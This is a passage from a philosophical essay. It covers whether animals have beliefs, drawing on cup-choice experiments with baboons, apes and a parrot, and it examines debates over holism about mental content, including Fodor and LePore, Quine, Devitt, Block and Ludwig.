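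No other animal has done as well. *Reasoning Through the Disjunctive Syllogism in Monkeys* (Ferrigno, Huang and Cantlon, 2021) tested olive baboons with two pairs of cups, letting them open one cup and then choose another. Only four of nine baboons passed the preliminary tests. After opening an empty cup, three of the four chose the other cup in that pair more often than chance. But after finding food, when they should have switched to the other pair, those three did so exactly at chance. *Do Monkeys and Young Children Understand Exclusive “Or” Relations?* (2021), a commentary by Gautam, Suddendorf and Redshaw, argues that the baboons therefore did not understand that only one cup in each pair could contain food. They were not just trying the nearest cup, though, because then they would also have stayed with the same pair after finding food.

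The chimpanzees in Uganda had the opposite difficulty. They usually went to the other pair when the experimenter removed food, but after seeing an empty cup they chose its partner only 48% of the time. This was still well above the 29% in a control condition, where the four cups stood in one group and the chimpanzees could not tell which were paired. Engelmann and colleagues concluded that the apes were probably doing something other than deduction.

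Jones and Call tested 19 bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans at an English zoo using two pairs of cups, with one piece of food hidden in each pair. After the experimenter opened one cup, a perfect reasoner would always stay with that pair if the cup was empty and always switch to the other pair if it held food. The apes switched 60% of the time after an empty cup and 69% after a cup with food. One five-year-old orangutan came close to perfect when she opened the first cup herself, switching 8% of the time after an empty cup and about 90% after finding food. Jones and Call then mixed in trials with both pieces of food in the same pair, so that an ape that found one should stay for the other. The orangutan sometimes left anyway, as if following a rule to move on after a success. In these mixed sessions, the apes at her zoo also stopped distinguishing between empty and full cups on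 the ordinary trials. They may never have understood the task, or the mixture may have demanded too much memory and attention.

Schubiger and colleagues tested apes without using empty containers. They hid the middles of two breadsticks, one whole and one broken, and slid one end of each back and forth. The far end moved only if the breadstick was whole. In the first of ten experiments, only one of 12 apes chose the whole breadstick more often than chance. From all ten, they concluded that orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of making the inference, but it evidently does not come easily to them.

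### Guesses and probabilities

Brian Leahy and Susan Carey have suggested why chimpanzees choose the certain cup only about half the time. On their view, animals and very young children don't consider several possibilities at once. They guess where each piece of food is and treat the guess as a fact. After seeing that A is empty, a chimpanzee is sure that there is food in B and also, say, in D, and picks one of them at random. This view fits a study described by Pepperberg and colleagues, in which apes usually put only one hand under a forked tube to catch a ball that could come out of either branch. Engelmann later found that chimpanzees would steady two platforms holding food when a stone might fall on either. But *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?* points out that they may have been protecting this food *and* that food, without thinking that the stone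 would hit one or the other.

Engelmann and colleagues also consider the possibility that chimpanzees adjust probabilities instead of deducing anything, but they object that this does not predict a figure near 50%. It does if chimpanzees choose each cup in proportion to its chance of holding food. After A turns out to be empty, the chances for B, C and D are 1, ½ and ½, so the apes should choose B with probability

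1 / (1 + ½ + ½) = ½.

However, neither this rule nor Leahy and Carey's view explains an earlier result from Hanus and Call. When chimpanzees could choose between a cup that certainly held food and four cups with one piece of food among them, they took the certain cup 78% of the time, while both explanations predict 50%. Chimpanzees seem to notice large differences in probability and miss smaller ones.

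Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, tested more directly whether learning about one cup affects what a chimpanzee thinks about another. They hid a grape under one of two cups and let the chimpanzee choose. Before opening the chosen cup, they offered to exchange it for half a grape in plain view. A chimpanzee that is sure of its choice should refuse. In the last of four experiments, they showed the chimpanzee what was under the other cup before making the offer. The nine chimpanzees took the half grape about 13% of the time on average when the other cup was empty, and about 71% of the time when it held the grape.

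The second figure might again mean only that they had seen the grape go. The first is more revealing. In an earlier experiment, eight of these chimpanzees had no information about the other cup and accepted the half grape 48% of the time on average. After seeing the other cup empty, they accepted it 12% of the time, and seven of the eight accepted it less often than before. The experiments were about a year apart and differed in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But the drop is what we would expect if seeing one cup empty made them surer of the other, since an animal thinking "maybe here, maybe there" would have had no reason to change.

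Jones and Call say they cannot tell whether the chimpanzees deduced where the grape was or merely thought one location more probable. This hardly matters for a small web of beliefs. If a change in one state makes an animal appropriately more or less confident in another, the two are connected, even if the animal has no concept of "or" and never becomes certain of anything. So even if Ben-Yami is right that no animal has shown a command of logical concepts, this does not count against Glock.

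### What would a pass show about content?

When an animal passes these tests, food in a particular place helps explain one of its states, and that state affects its other states and its choices in suitable ways. The animal need not have our concept of a cup. Griffin may know nothing about drinking from cups or who makes them, and the experiments did not require him to.

He need not think in anything like sentences either. Pepperberg and colleagues suggest that he might have a picture-like model of the tray, with a mark for each nut, and cross out a place when he sees that it is empty, which would require no mental symbol for "not". But crossing out one cup would still have to make him favour its partner over the cups on the other side, so the model would have the kind of connections that a small web needs. Davidson would deny that this is enough for belief, because he thought a believer must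 understand that it can be mistaken, and the cup tests do not test for that understanding.

Griffin's gambling suggests another way to recognise a belief. In *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, Starzak and Newen hold that the mark of a belief is that it isn't tied to any particular action. Someone who believes that the sun is shining may go to the beach to get a tan, or stay at home to avoid skin cancer. By contrast, some ants carry a dead nestmate out of the nest when they smell oleic acid on it, and their behaviour can be predicted from the smell alone. Piping plovers are a harder case. A plover with a nest nearby pretends to have a broken wing to lure a predator away, and it can learn which people are harmless. But it has only this one response to anything it takes to be a predator on foot, so Starzak and Newen do not count its representation of predators as a belief. Griffin's apparent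 expectation of a nut led him to take the nut on some trials and to pass it up for a possible Skittle on others.

### Can we say what an animal believes?

Stephen Stich raised a different objection in 1979. As Starzak and Newen explain it, he allowed that an animal might have beliefs, with a much smaller web than ours, but thought that we could never say what they were. We can put someone's belief into our own words only if we share enough of that person's other beliefs, and we don't share enough with a dog or a parrot. The objection can be set out in two premises:

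1. We are justified in saying that an animal has beliefs only if we are justified in saying *which* beliefs it has.
2. We are never justified in saying which beliefs an animal has.

If both are true, we are never justified in saying that an animal has beliefs.

Starzak and Newen reject both premises. Against the first, they argue that an animal's behaviour as a whole can show that it has beliefs, or states much like them, even if we cannot state their contents exactly. To explain why Max took his umbrella, we have to say that he believed it was raining. But we can tell that he has beliefs at all from how he combines information and adapts his behaviour to what he wants.

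Crelier (2022), in *Attributing Psychological Predicates to Non-human Animals*, makes a similar point about attitudes such as remembering, and discusses an experiment on rats. The rats smelled five to twelve odours in a row and then had to pick out, for example, the second to last. They might have done this by judging how faint their memory of each odour was, so the experimenters changed the intervals to make faintness misleading. The rats still chose correctly more often than chance. This is good evidence that they remembered the order, though nobody can say what the odours are like for a rat.

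This reply does not eliminate content entirely. The experimenters could not have designed the test without supposing that the rats remembered something about the order of the odours. Likewise, the trials with the Skittle make sense only if Griffin expected a nut roughly where we would say it was. Rejecting the second premise, as Starzak and Newen also do, is therefore more promising. On this view, an approximate statement of what an animal believes can be good enough to explain its behaviour.

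Experiments can also improve the approximation. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that a chimpanzee may think that the food is somewhere over there, in one pair of cups, rather than in a particular cup. This would explain some of its choices, and they can test it against others. We can also make sense of asking whether Griffin thinks that the nut is under the yellow cover or in a cup on his left, whereas Davidson found it hard to make sense of asking whether Malcolm's dog thought that the cat had gone up the oldest tree in sight. The yellow cover was always on Griffin's left, so his choices so far fit both answers, but an experimenter could move it to the other side and see where he looks.

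## If a belief depends on some others, must it depend on all of them?

Suppose Griffin did expect a nut under the yellow cover, and this expectation was a belief because it was connected to a few of his other states. A critic can ask why only those few should matter. Griffin presumably also had beliefs about Skittles, his keepers and the colour green, and most of these have some link with the nut. If nobody can say why some links help determine what he believes and others do not, perhaps all of them do.

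The best-known version of this argument comes from two philosophers who reject its conclusion. Fodor and LePore set it out in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* (1991), roughly like this:

1. An expression's inferential links with other expressions at least partly constitute its meaning.
2. No principle separates the links that do this from the links that do not.
3. Therefore all of its inferential links constitute its meaning.

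Fodor and LePore meant the argument to apply to thoughts as well as words, and they used it to reject its own first premise. Michael Devitt explains in *Coming to our Senses* (1995) that Fodor is as sure as any holist that if some links count, they all do. But Fodor thinks holism is "a crazy doctrine", so he concludes that none count. If he is right, there is no stable position between atomism and strict holism. LePore later admitted that he and Fodor had trouble finding a holist who had stated the argument.

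Fodor and LePore conceded that the argument looks like a slippery slope. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but it doesn't follow that a single grain is a heap. LePore came to doubt the comparison, because an argument about heaps repeats one small step many times and this argument has no such step. He suggested reading the second premise as the claim that inferential links do not differ in whether they fix meaning. The argument is then valid, but a moderate holist has no reason to accept the premise, since she thinks they do differ. The premise is easier to accept if it means only that nobody has found a general rule for telling the links apart. But then the conclusion doesn't follow, because the links could still differ, just as gold and fool's gold did during the centuries when people could sort them but couldn't say what the difference was.

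### Quine's attack on truth by meaning

Fodor and LePore relied on Quine to show that the line does not exist, not just that nobody has found it. Philosophers had long distinguished analytic truths, such as "All bachelors are unmarried", which hold by meaning alone, from synthetic truths, such as "Some bachelors live in Leeds", which depend on the facts. A moderate holist could use this distinction to draw the line. She could say that Anna's belief about the oak depends on her belief that oaks are trees, because that is analytic, but not on her beliefs about the price of milk.

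In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine argued that nobody had explained the distinction. A sentence could be called analytic if replacing some of its words with synonyms turns it into a truth of logic, but this definition requires an explanation of synonymy. Quine found that every such explanation relied on analyticity or on something just as obscure. This circle is especially awkward for someone who thinks that meaning consists of inferential role, because she would have to explain meaning by analytic inferences and then explain those inferences by meaning. Quine also argued that no statement is immune to revision, and mentioned a proposal to give up the logical law of excluded middle to simplify quantum mechanics.

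Devitt (1997), in *Precis of Coming to Our Senses*, replies that revisability concerns how we know things, while the moderate view concerns what meaning consists of. If the meaning of "bachelor" is partly constituted by its link with "unmarried", then "All bachelors are unmarried" is true because of this link and the logical truth that whoever is unmarried is unmarried. It doesn't follow that anyone can know the sentence is true without experience. On Devitt's view, understanding a word is a skill, like riding a bicycle, and people can have it without knowing anything about what the word's meaning consists of. Evidence could also lead someone to give the sentence up, even if they then meant something different by "bachelor".

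Paul Boghossian's reply is more radical, because it allows Quine to be right that there are no analytic truths. Fodor and LePore assumed that if you must accept an inference to mean what you do by a word, the inference is valid by virtue of meaning. Boghossian (1994) points out in *Inferential Role Semantics and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* that having to *regard* something as true does not make it true. Suppose that nobody could think about cats without believing that they are animals. Hilary Putnam imagined discovering that cats are robots controlled from Mars. If we discovered this, that belief would turn out to be false, even though thinking about cats had required it. So an inference can help fix content without being analytic.

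Boghossian adds that Quine himself held a view of this kind about logic. Quine thought that if someone seems to deny simple logical truths, we should conclude that they mean something else by "and" or "all". But he denied that these truths hold by virtue of meaning.

Boghossian had also argued, in *Does an Inferential Role Semantics Rest Upon a Mistake?* (1993), that the appeal to Quine proves too much. If "vixen" and "female fox" mean the same, the inference from one to the other is valid by meaning and logic alone. Anyone who believes there are facts about meaning should therefore expect some analytic truths, whatever theory of meaning they hold. Fodor and LePore had made this point themselves. They noted that on a behaviourist theory like B. F. Skinner's, a speaker might have two words, "dog" and "shmog", prompted by exactly the same stimuli. "Whatever is a dog is a shmog" would then be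 analytic for that speaker. So Fodor and LePore cannot argue against holists that nothing is analytic without giving up their own view that words have meanings.

Fodor and LePore replied that Quine had instead shown that there are no inferences one must accept to mean what one does. Boghossian answers that they are simply denying the theory they were supposed to refute. He seems right, and without Quine's argument the second premise has little support. But Boghossian concedes that nobody has managed to say which inferences fix meaning, and that for all he knows nobody can.

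### How many beliefs make a quorum?

When the argument is about beliefs, it also matters whether a belief needs particular others or only some others. Suppose the first premise says just that anyone who believes one thing, say Smith, must believe something else too. Then no particular belief is required, and the second premise has nothing to compare with the beliefs that are optional. LePore therefore reconstructed the argument using the stronger claim:

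1. For every proposition *p*, there is another proposition *q* that Smith must believe in order to believe *p*.
2. There is no principled difference between the propositions that Smith must believe in order to believe *p* and those he need not believe.
3. So if Smith believes *p*, he believes every proposition.

LePore accepts that this version is valid, but its conclusion is obviously false, since Smith would have to believe both that the cat is in the oak and that it is not. The conclusion also differs from strict holism, which makes each belief depend on all of Smith's other beliefs, not on every proposition. LePore concludes that at least one premise must be false, and that he and Fodor did not help holists by attributing the argument to them.

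Davidson and Glock can reject the first premise, because neither thinks there is a fixed list of required beliefs. Fodor and LePore set the weaker claim aside because, as Ludwig explains, it puts no limits on *which* other contents a thinker must have. That is a fair reason to think it isn't holism about content. But a minimal network requires only a claim of intermediate strength, that the believer must have some beliefs from a related group.

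A belief may depend on some others without depending on all of them. Compare a committee of twelve that needs a quorum of five to take decisions. Any member can stay at home if enough others come, so there is no principled difference between members who must attend and members who need not. It doesn't follow that all twelve must attend. Likewise, Anna may need some beliefs about trees, climbing or cats to believe that the cat is in the oak, even though she could do without any one of them.

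The critic can ask instead what decides which beliefs belong to the group. If beliefs about trees count, perhaps beliefs about squirrels do too, and then beliefs about koalas and Australia. But enlarging the group makes the requirement easier to meet, just as the committee could reach its quorum more easily if members of the public counted towards it. If the group included every belief, Anna would need only some other beliefs, on any subject. There may be a slippery slope here, but it leads to the weakest form of dependence rather than to strict holism.

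This answers the argument only as far as it concerns what a creature *must* believe. Anna has far more beliefs than she needs, and we can still ask which of them help determine the content of her belief about the cat. If she believes that koalas live in Australia, a moderate holist can either say that this contributes nothing to that content, and then has to explain what does, or agree with Jackman that every belief contributes.

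### Devitt's line and Yen's objection

Devitt tries to separate the inferential links that make up a meaning from those that don't. He thinks the demand for a principled basis for this distinction can mean two things. It might be a request to explain why some property, such as being a planet, is made up of certain features and not others. Devitt thinks this needs no answer, because that may just be how the world is. It might also be a request to explain why a particular set of inferential links deserves to count as a *meaning*. Devitt accepts that this needs an answer, and he proposes that links count when they help determine what a word or thought refers to.

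One of Devitt's examples shows how this might work. A detective called Ralph has no suspect in Smith's murder, but he thinks that Smith's murderer is insane. The murderer is a gangster called Big Felix. Ralph's thought is about Big Felix because "Smith's murderer" applies to whoever murdered Smith. If Big Felix turned out to be sane, Ralph would have been wrong about him. On Devitt's proposal, the link with having murdered Smith is part of the meaning of "Smith's murderer", but the link with being insane is not.

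LePore and Fodor had doubted that any such criterion could be found unless it appealed to how people come to accept inferences. *Coming to our Senses* quotes their joke that the distinguishing feature might be an inference's length, or whether it occurs on a Tuesday. Reference is a more serious candidate. Devitt defends it by arguing that we attribute beliefs to explain what people do and to learn about the world from what they think, and that both purposes require properties that many different people can have. He compares this with economics, which would be useless if it defined a capitalist by every feature of the world economy at a particular moment.

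Devitt's proposal would keep moderate holism from leading to strict holism, but it would not show, as moderate holists might want, that every belief needs others. Devitt also thinks that some words must get their reference at least partly from direct causal links with the world. People often use a name successfully though they know little about its bearer or are badly mistaken about him, so their descriptions cannot fix its reference. If causal links alone connect Anna's concept of a cat with cats, then no inference counts towards its meaning, and the atomists are right about that concept.

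Yen grants that Devitt has offered a principled line, which few moderates have attempted, but thinks Devitt has given no good reason to prefer his view to holism. Following Joseph Levine, Yen argues that our explanations of behaviour may work even if the properties we mention are not the whole reason they work. In Yen's example, we can explain why a match lit by saying that someone struck it, but it would not have lit without oxygen.

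Yen also objects to the common argument that a link does not matter if the meaning seems to stay the same without it. Someone who stops believing that bachelors are frustrated may still seem to mean the same thing by "bachelor", but this doesn't show that frustration was never part of the meaning. Similarly, a force depends on mass even though it can stay the same when the mass changes, if something else changes to compensate. To exclude the link with frustration, one would have to show that no other link had changed and made up for the difference, which is hard if the links depend on one another. Yen concludes that moderates still need a principled way to separate the links that matter from those that don't, and asks why, without one, somebody who has given up atomism should not go all the way to holism.

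Yen has a good objection to anyone who claims to know that a belief depends on just three or four others. But failing to show that a link contributes nothing is not evidence that it contributes something, so the holist needs an argument too. The holism that Yen defends also lets different sets of links fix the same meaning, which strict holism does not. Yen's objection therefore does not refute Jackman's moderate holism.

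### Pet fish and brown cows

Fodor and LePore also argued that an expression's meaning *cannot* consist of all its inferential links. They started from the principle that language is compositional, which means that the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. This would explain how people understand sentences they have never heard before, and why any language with a sentence that means that John loves Mary also has one that means that Mary loves John.

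Pet fish are the standard example of how a theory can violate this principle. Some psychologists have held that a concept is a prototype, which is roughly a description of a typical case. A typical pet is a cat or a dog, and a typical fish might be a trout. A typical pet fish is a goldfish, which isn't a typical pet or a typical fish, so nobody could work out the prototype for "pet fish" from the prototypes for "pet" and "fish". Stainton and Viger (2000), reviewing Fodor's book *Concepts*, list the failure of prototypes to combine among his familiar complaints about rival theories.

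Inferential roles seem to have the same problem. If Anna believes that pet fish live in bowls, she can infer "lives in a bowl" from "pet fish". But she cannot infer it from "pet" or "fish" alone, so this part of the phrase's role does not seem to come from the roles of its two words. Fodor and LePore's own example was someone who thinks that brown cows are dangerous.

They thought that replacing strict inferences with probabilities would not help. Suppose there are 1,000 cows and 1,000 brown things, including ten brown cows. Anna thinks that nine of the brown cows are dangerous and that nothing else is. Her nephew thinks that nine cows are dangerous, none of them brown, and that nine brown things are dangerous, none of them a cow. They then assign these probabilities:

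| Probability of being dangerous | Anna | Her nephew |
|---|---|---|
| A cow | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| A brown thing | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| A brown cow | 90% | 0% |

They agree about cows and about brown things but not about brown cows, so the probabilities for the parts do not determine the probability for the whole.

One could avoid the problem by counting only analytic inferences, such as the one from "brown cow" to "animal", which does come from the meaning of "cow", but this again requires the distinction that Quine rejected. Fodor and LePore concluded that if the analytic/synthetic distinction is sound, there is a principled way to separate the inferential links that fix meaning from the rest, and if it is not, no inferential links fix meaning at all. Either way, one premise of the argument from "some" to "all" is false. McCullagh notes that the objection from compositionality applies only to theories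 that count many more inferences than the analytic ones. A moderate who counts only a few inferences may escape it if she can say which ones count.

Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, defends the theories on which everything counts, replying that Fodor and LePore left out much of the role of each part. For example, if someone infers "dangerous" from "rattling snake", they also infer "dangerous if rattling" from "snake", and this inference belongs to the role of "snake". Anna and her nephew agree about how likely a cow is to be dangerous, but not about how likely it is to be dangerous *if it is brown*. Their roles for "cow" therefore already differ, which explains why they disagree about brown cows. Likewise, the role of "fish" includes "lives in a bowl if it is a pet". Block calls this hyper-compositionality. Boghossian, who rejects strict holism for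 other reasons, agrees that it does not violate compositionality.

Block's answer makes strict holism consistent with compositionality, but it does not explain how people understand new combinations. On his account, the parts determine the whole only because everything about the whole is already in the parts. The role of "fish" already has to include inferences about pet fish, so someone who has never heard of pet fish cannot use that role to work out what the phrase means. Block accepts this and says that holists need a separate psychological theory of how people understand new combinations. But explaining that understanding was one of the main reasons for insisting on compositionality.

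Fodor and LePore also complained that if "dangerous" is part of the meaning of "snake" in this way, then "Rattling snakes are dangerous" becomes analytic, or true by virtue of meaning, which they called "perfectly mad". Block answers that inferential role fixes only *narrow* content, the part of content that depends on what is in the thinker's head. He imagines an exact double of himself on another planet, where the man called Feynman was a front for a shy genius. Block and his double both say "Feynman was a genius" with the same narrow content, but only Block is right. Narrow content is therefore not true or false by itself, so it can't be analytic. Boghossian thinks this follows trivially from how Block defines narrow content. But Block does not need this defence if Boghossian is right that a belief can be required without being true. A holist can then count the inference from "rattling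 snake" to "dangerous" as part of the meaning without making it valid.

### Does strict holism contradict itself?

Ludwig argues against strict holism without relying on any theory of language, starting instead from how we count beliefs. Suppose that nobody can believe that something is a giraffe without believing that it is an animal. These are still two beliefs, because someone can believe that it is an animal without believing that it is a giraffe. His general rule is that two beliefs are different if and only if it is possible to have at least one of them without the other.

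Now imagine a creature with just two beliefs, that the cat is in the oak and that the dog is in the garden. (Strict holists require many more, but two are enough to show the problem.)

1. According to strict holism, each belief has its content partly because the other has the content it does.
2. So the creature could not have the belief about the cat without the belief about the dog, or the belief about the dog without the belief about the cat.
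3. By Ludwig's rule, they are therefore the same belief.
4. But strict holism also says that the creature has more than one belief.

Adding more beliefs would not help, because the argument applies to every pair of them. The holist could drop the claim that believers have many beliefs, but then every believer would have exactly one, which holists most wanted to deny. Or she could drop the claim that each content depends on every other, but that would leave her with only robust anatomism, the claim that beliefs come in large numbers.

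She might instead look for another way to count beliefs. Holists often compare beliefs to knots in a net, where each belief gets its content from its position. Ludwig objects that this assumes we can tell the knots apart before we know their contents. We might do so by their effects, since the belief about the cat makes Anna fetch a ladder and the belief about the dog makes her shut the gate. But Ludwig thinks his rule will apply to these effects too if we distinguish them finely enough to match our ordinary distinctions between beliefs. He also doesn't think it helps to suppose that the brain stores beliefs as sentences with different shapes. Which shapes count as the same symbol depends on somebody's interests, so a difference in shape cannot be what makes two beliefs different.

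In conversation with Ludwig, Fodor suggested a better way to avoid this problem. Perhaps contents are independent of one another, and strict holism only limits which of them a person can believe together. Similarly, a shop might sell playing cards only in complete packs, but each pack still contains 52 different cards. Ludwig replies that we ordinarily tell contents apart by asking whether someone could believe one without the other, so the problem returns. This reply isn't convincing for the beliefs about the cat and the dog. It could be true that the cat is in the oak and false that the dog is in the garden, which is enough to show that the contents differ, whatever anyone is able to believe. Ludwig's test is more useful for contents that are true in exactly the same circumstances, such as two different theorems of arithmetic.

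But Ludwig also seems right to reply that Fodor's suggestion is not holism about content, because contents no longer depend on one another. A strict holist can therefore avoid the contradiction only by adopting a different view, on which each belief has its content independently of the others but nobody can have one belief without having the whole set.

Ludwig's rule also affects moderate holists. Suppose one of them held that a dog can believe that the cat is in the oak only if it believes that the smell at the foot of the oak is fresh, and vice versa. By Ludwig's rule, the dog would have one belief, not a web of two. This holist can avoid that result by saying that each belief needs *some* support from a group of related beliefs. The dog could then believe that the cat is in the oak because it heard rustling in the leaves, even if it smelled nothing.

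## Does strict holism make it impossible to compare theories or share beliefs?

Even if strict holism can be stated without contradiction, most philosophers reject it because of what it implies about people who disagree. Jackman gives the example of Peter, who believes that elephants are afraid of mice, and Mary, who doesn't. Both would say that elephants are big animals, and we would normally count this as a shared belief, but Fodor and LePore argued that strict holists cannot.

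Suppose that Peter and Mary each have an opinion on the same thousand sentences, and that they agree about 999 of them. They differ only over "Elephants are afraid of mice". The objection then goes like this:

1. The content of each of a person's beliefs depends on all of that person's other beliefs.
2. Any difference in those other beliefs makes a difference to the content.
3. Peter has a belief about elephants and mice that Mary lacks.
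4. So each of the 999 sentences expresses one belief when Peter accepts it and a different belief when Mary does.
5. Peter and Mary therefore share no beliefs at all.

We have to count sentences rather than beliefs because, if the conclusion is true, Peter and Mary share no beliefs. The same reasoning applies to one person at two times. If Mary adopts Peter's opinion about mice, she loses every belief she had before, including those about the price of milk. This reasoning rests on what Jackman calls the instability thesis, the claim that any change in someone's attitude to a sentence changes the meanings of its words and the contents of the associated beliefs.

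In *Multiple Meanings and the Stability of Content*, Margolis and Laurence (1998) trace how such a change would spread. A boy called Larry, who thinks of birds as feathered flying animals, learns something new about feathers. This changes his concept of a feather, and therefore his concept of a bird. Since he believes that birds are animals, his concept of an animal changes too, followed by his concept of a human and his concept of his mother. One of his ways of recognising birds is that his mother calls them birds, so the content of that method changes as well, though it has nothing to do with feathers.

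### Theories that cannot contradict each other

Fodor and LePore thought that strict holism would also make it impossible to compare scientific theories. By the early 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus did not move quite as Newton's theory predicted. Two astronomers could have accepted the same physics and observations but disagreed about whether an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course. In 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune close to where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated it should be. We would say that the astronomer who believed in the unseen planet had been right and the other wrong.

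According to strict holism, the two astronomers had different concepts of a planet, of Uranus and of gravity because they disagreed about one planet. The sentence "There is a planet beyond Uranus" therefore had a different content for each of them, and the second astronomer never denied what the first one asserted. Galle's discovery could show that the first astronomer's belief was true without showing that the second had made a mistake.

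The astronomers' beliefs can differ in content and still be about the same things, just as Pierre's beliefs about London and Londres are about one city. But if the whole web of beliefs also determines what a word refers to, and any difference in the web changes the word's reference, then "Uranus" in one theory need not refer to the planet that the other theory calls Uranus.

Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend both made a similar claim in 1962, that rival scientific theories can be incommensurable. One of Kuhn's examples was the word "mass". In Newton's physics mass is always conserved, while in Einstein's it can be converted into energy, and Kuhn concluded that the two theories use the word for different things. But he was writing about scientific revolutions, not every difference of opinion. He later traced incommensurability to limited groups of terms that classify things differently, and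 thought that other words keep their meanings. He also thought that incommensurable theories can be compared. The side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable, because no unit fits a whole number of times into both, but we can compare their lengths as precisely as we like. Strict holism goes much further, since it implies that two astronomers who disagree about a single planet share no words with the same meaning.

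If strict holism is true, two astronomers with different theories cannot compare them by appeal to a shared observational belief. When they look at the same point of light through a telescope, even "There is a light there" has a different content for each of them. By contrast, Fodor defended the idea in *Observation Reconsidered* (1984) that creatures with the same perceptual psychology, given the same stimulation, will generally arrive at the same observational beliefs, whatever theories they hold. He listed holism about meaning among the arguments that philosophers had used against a serious distinction between observation and inference.

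LePore lists incompatibility with scientific realism among the problems with extreme holism. Realists usually think that later theories describe the same things as earlier ones, only better, which requires some way of saying that the things are the same. Jacob reports that Fodor thought holism opened the way to relativism, which he found deeply threatening, and that it also threatened psychological laws.

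### Changing one's mind

Strict holism also creates problems for everyday reasoning. Block, in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, takes the sentence "Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon". Someone who accepts it and later rejects it has changed what they infer from it. If all of these inferences help determine its meaning, then what the person now rejects is not what they used to accept, and it is hard to see how anyone could reason their way out of a belief.

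Drawing a new conclusion is equally difficult. Suppose Anna believes that the cat is in the oak and that no cat in the oak can get down by itself, and she concludes that this cat cannot get down by itself. The conclusion is a new belief, so it changes the contents of her other beliefs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, her words mean something different in the conclusion than they did in the premises, which makes the inference invalid. If she repeats the argument afterwards, it will be valid because the premises now have the new meanings too, but that is not the reasoning that led her to the conclusion.

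Communication is possible, strictly speaking, only between people who already agree about everything, and they have nothing to tell each other.

Fodor was especially worried about psychology. We explain why people run from fires by saying that they believe they are in danger, and we expect this explanation to work for many people. As Senor summarises Fodor's argument, if no two people ever have the same belief, psychology's generalisations will not apply from one person to another.

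Block's partial answer to this is that a psychological law need not specify any particular content. The law could be that, for any action and any goal, someone who wants the goal and believes the action is necessary for it will try to perform the action. This could be true of everyone even if no two people ever had the same goal, because it requires only that a person's own desire and belief concern the same goal. Strict holists can allow this at any one moment, though they have more trouble if the person learns something between forming the desire and acting on it.

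Block adds that a law about the belief that one is in danger might be no more necessary to psychology than a law about slippery rocks on mountain tops is to physics. Physicists use laws about all objects to explain how such rocks damage cars on the road below. He also compares holistic mental states to the total state of a computer, meaning everything in its memory and on its disk. Such a state hardly ever recurs, but there are still laws about how one total state leads to the next. This shows that strict holism is compatible with *some* psychological laws, but it doesn't restore the ordinary explanation that several people left a cinema because they all believed it was on fire.

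### Similar contents

Many holists accept that people never share exactly the same belief but think their beliefs can be similar enough. Peter's belief that elephants are big is almost the same as Mary's, so they can understand each other well enough for practical purposes. Pessin's *In Defense of Conceptual Holism* (1995) similarly replies to Fodor and LePore that holism has these problems in principle but avoids them in practice.

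Block supports the appeal to similarity by comparing it with degrees of belief. Suppose someone is 99% sure of each of a hundred unrelated claims. The probability that all of them are true is about 37%. If we could describe people only as believing or disbelieving, we would have to say that this person believes each claim but disbelieves that they are all true, which is a contradiction. The contradiction disappears when we use degrees of belief instead. Block suggests the puzzles about changing one's mind may likewise disappear if we replace "same meaning" and "different meaning" with degrees of similarity.

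Fodor and LePore answered that similarity presupposes identity. The obvious reason to think that two people mean something similar by "cat" is that both believe that cats are mammals, make good pets and are usually smaller than dogs. But they share these beliefs only if they mean the same by "mammal", "pet" and "dog", which strict holists deny. If these words are also only similar in meaning, we have to explain that similarity too.

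This is a good objection to measuring similarity by counting shared beliefs, but it does not show that all similarity requires something identical. An oak 20 metres tall is similar in height to one 20.1 metres tall, although their heights are not identical. We can compare them because we can measure both on the same scale. Holists therefore need dimensions along which to compare the contents of different people's beliefs, and Block concedes that nobody has suggested specific ones. One could also try to compare the overall shapes of two webs of belief without first matching any of their parts, as researchers have done with neural networks.

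Even with a scale, similarity would not fully restore disagreement. If Anna says that the oak is exactly 20 metres tall and her nephew says that it isn't exactly 20.1 metres tall, their claims concern very similar heights, but both can be true. Similarly, one astronomer can accept a sentence and another can reject one with very similar content without either being wrong. A holist can say that they *nearly* disagree, and often this may be close enough. But some people's beliefs are not even similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Omaha. Someone who grew up there has thousands of beliefs about the city and someone who has never visited may have hardly any, yet they can still disagree about whether it is in Nebraska.

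Eric Lormand tried to do without similarity by giving each concept many meanings. Larry recognises birds as feathered flying animals, as things his mother calls birds, and as things that look enough like birds he has seen before. His brother Moe, who may be blind, recognises them only as things their mother calls birds. Lormand counts each way of recognising birds as a separate meaning, so the brothers share one meaning of "bird" but not the others. When Larry changes his mind about feathers, he keeps most of the meanings he had.

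Margolis and Laurence reply that these meanings are no more stable than the concept was. The test "what Mother calls a bird" contains the concept of a mother, which changes with the rest of the web. They add that counting shared meanings can match the wrong concepts. Suppose Larry wrongly believes that birds croak and that a girl called Susie fears them, while Moe believes both things about frogs. Larry's concept of a bird might then have more in common with Moe's concept of a frog than with Moe's concept of a bird. Lormand also suggested adding a word's referent to its list of meanings. That part of the list would be stable, but only because it does not depend on the web.

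### Narrow and wide content

Two-factor theories openly rely on something outside the web of belief. Narrow content depends on what is in the thinker's head and can be holistic to any degree, while wide content consists of what her words refer to and the conditions under which her beliefs are true. The two astronomers have different narrow contents, but "Uranus" refers to the same planet for both, and "planet" refers to the same class of objects. One accepts a sentence that is true if and only if there is a planet beyond Uranus, and the other rejects a sentence with the same truth condition, so they contradict each other.

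This may be the best answer to the objection about comparing theories. It also lets us measure how similar two people's narrow contents are by how many of the same inferences they make, where we identify the inferences by their wide contents. But, as Margolis and Laurence point out, a theory of this kind makes content stable only to the extent that it is not holistic. If causal links fix wide content, then holists are relying on the atomists' explanation of how the astronomers can disagree.

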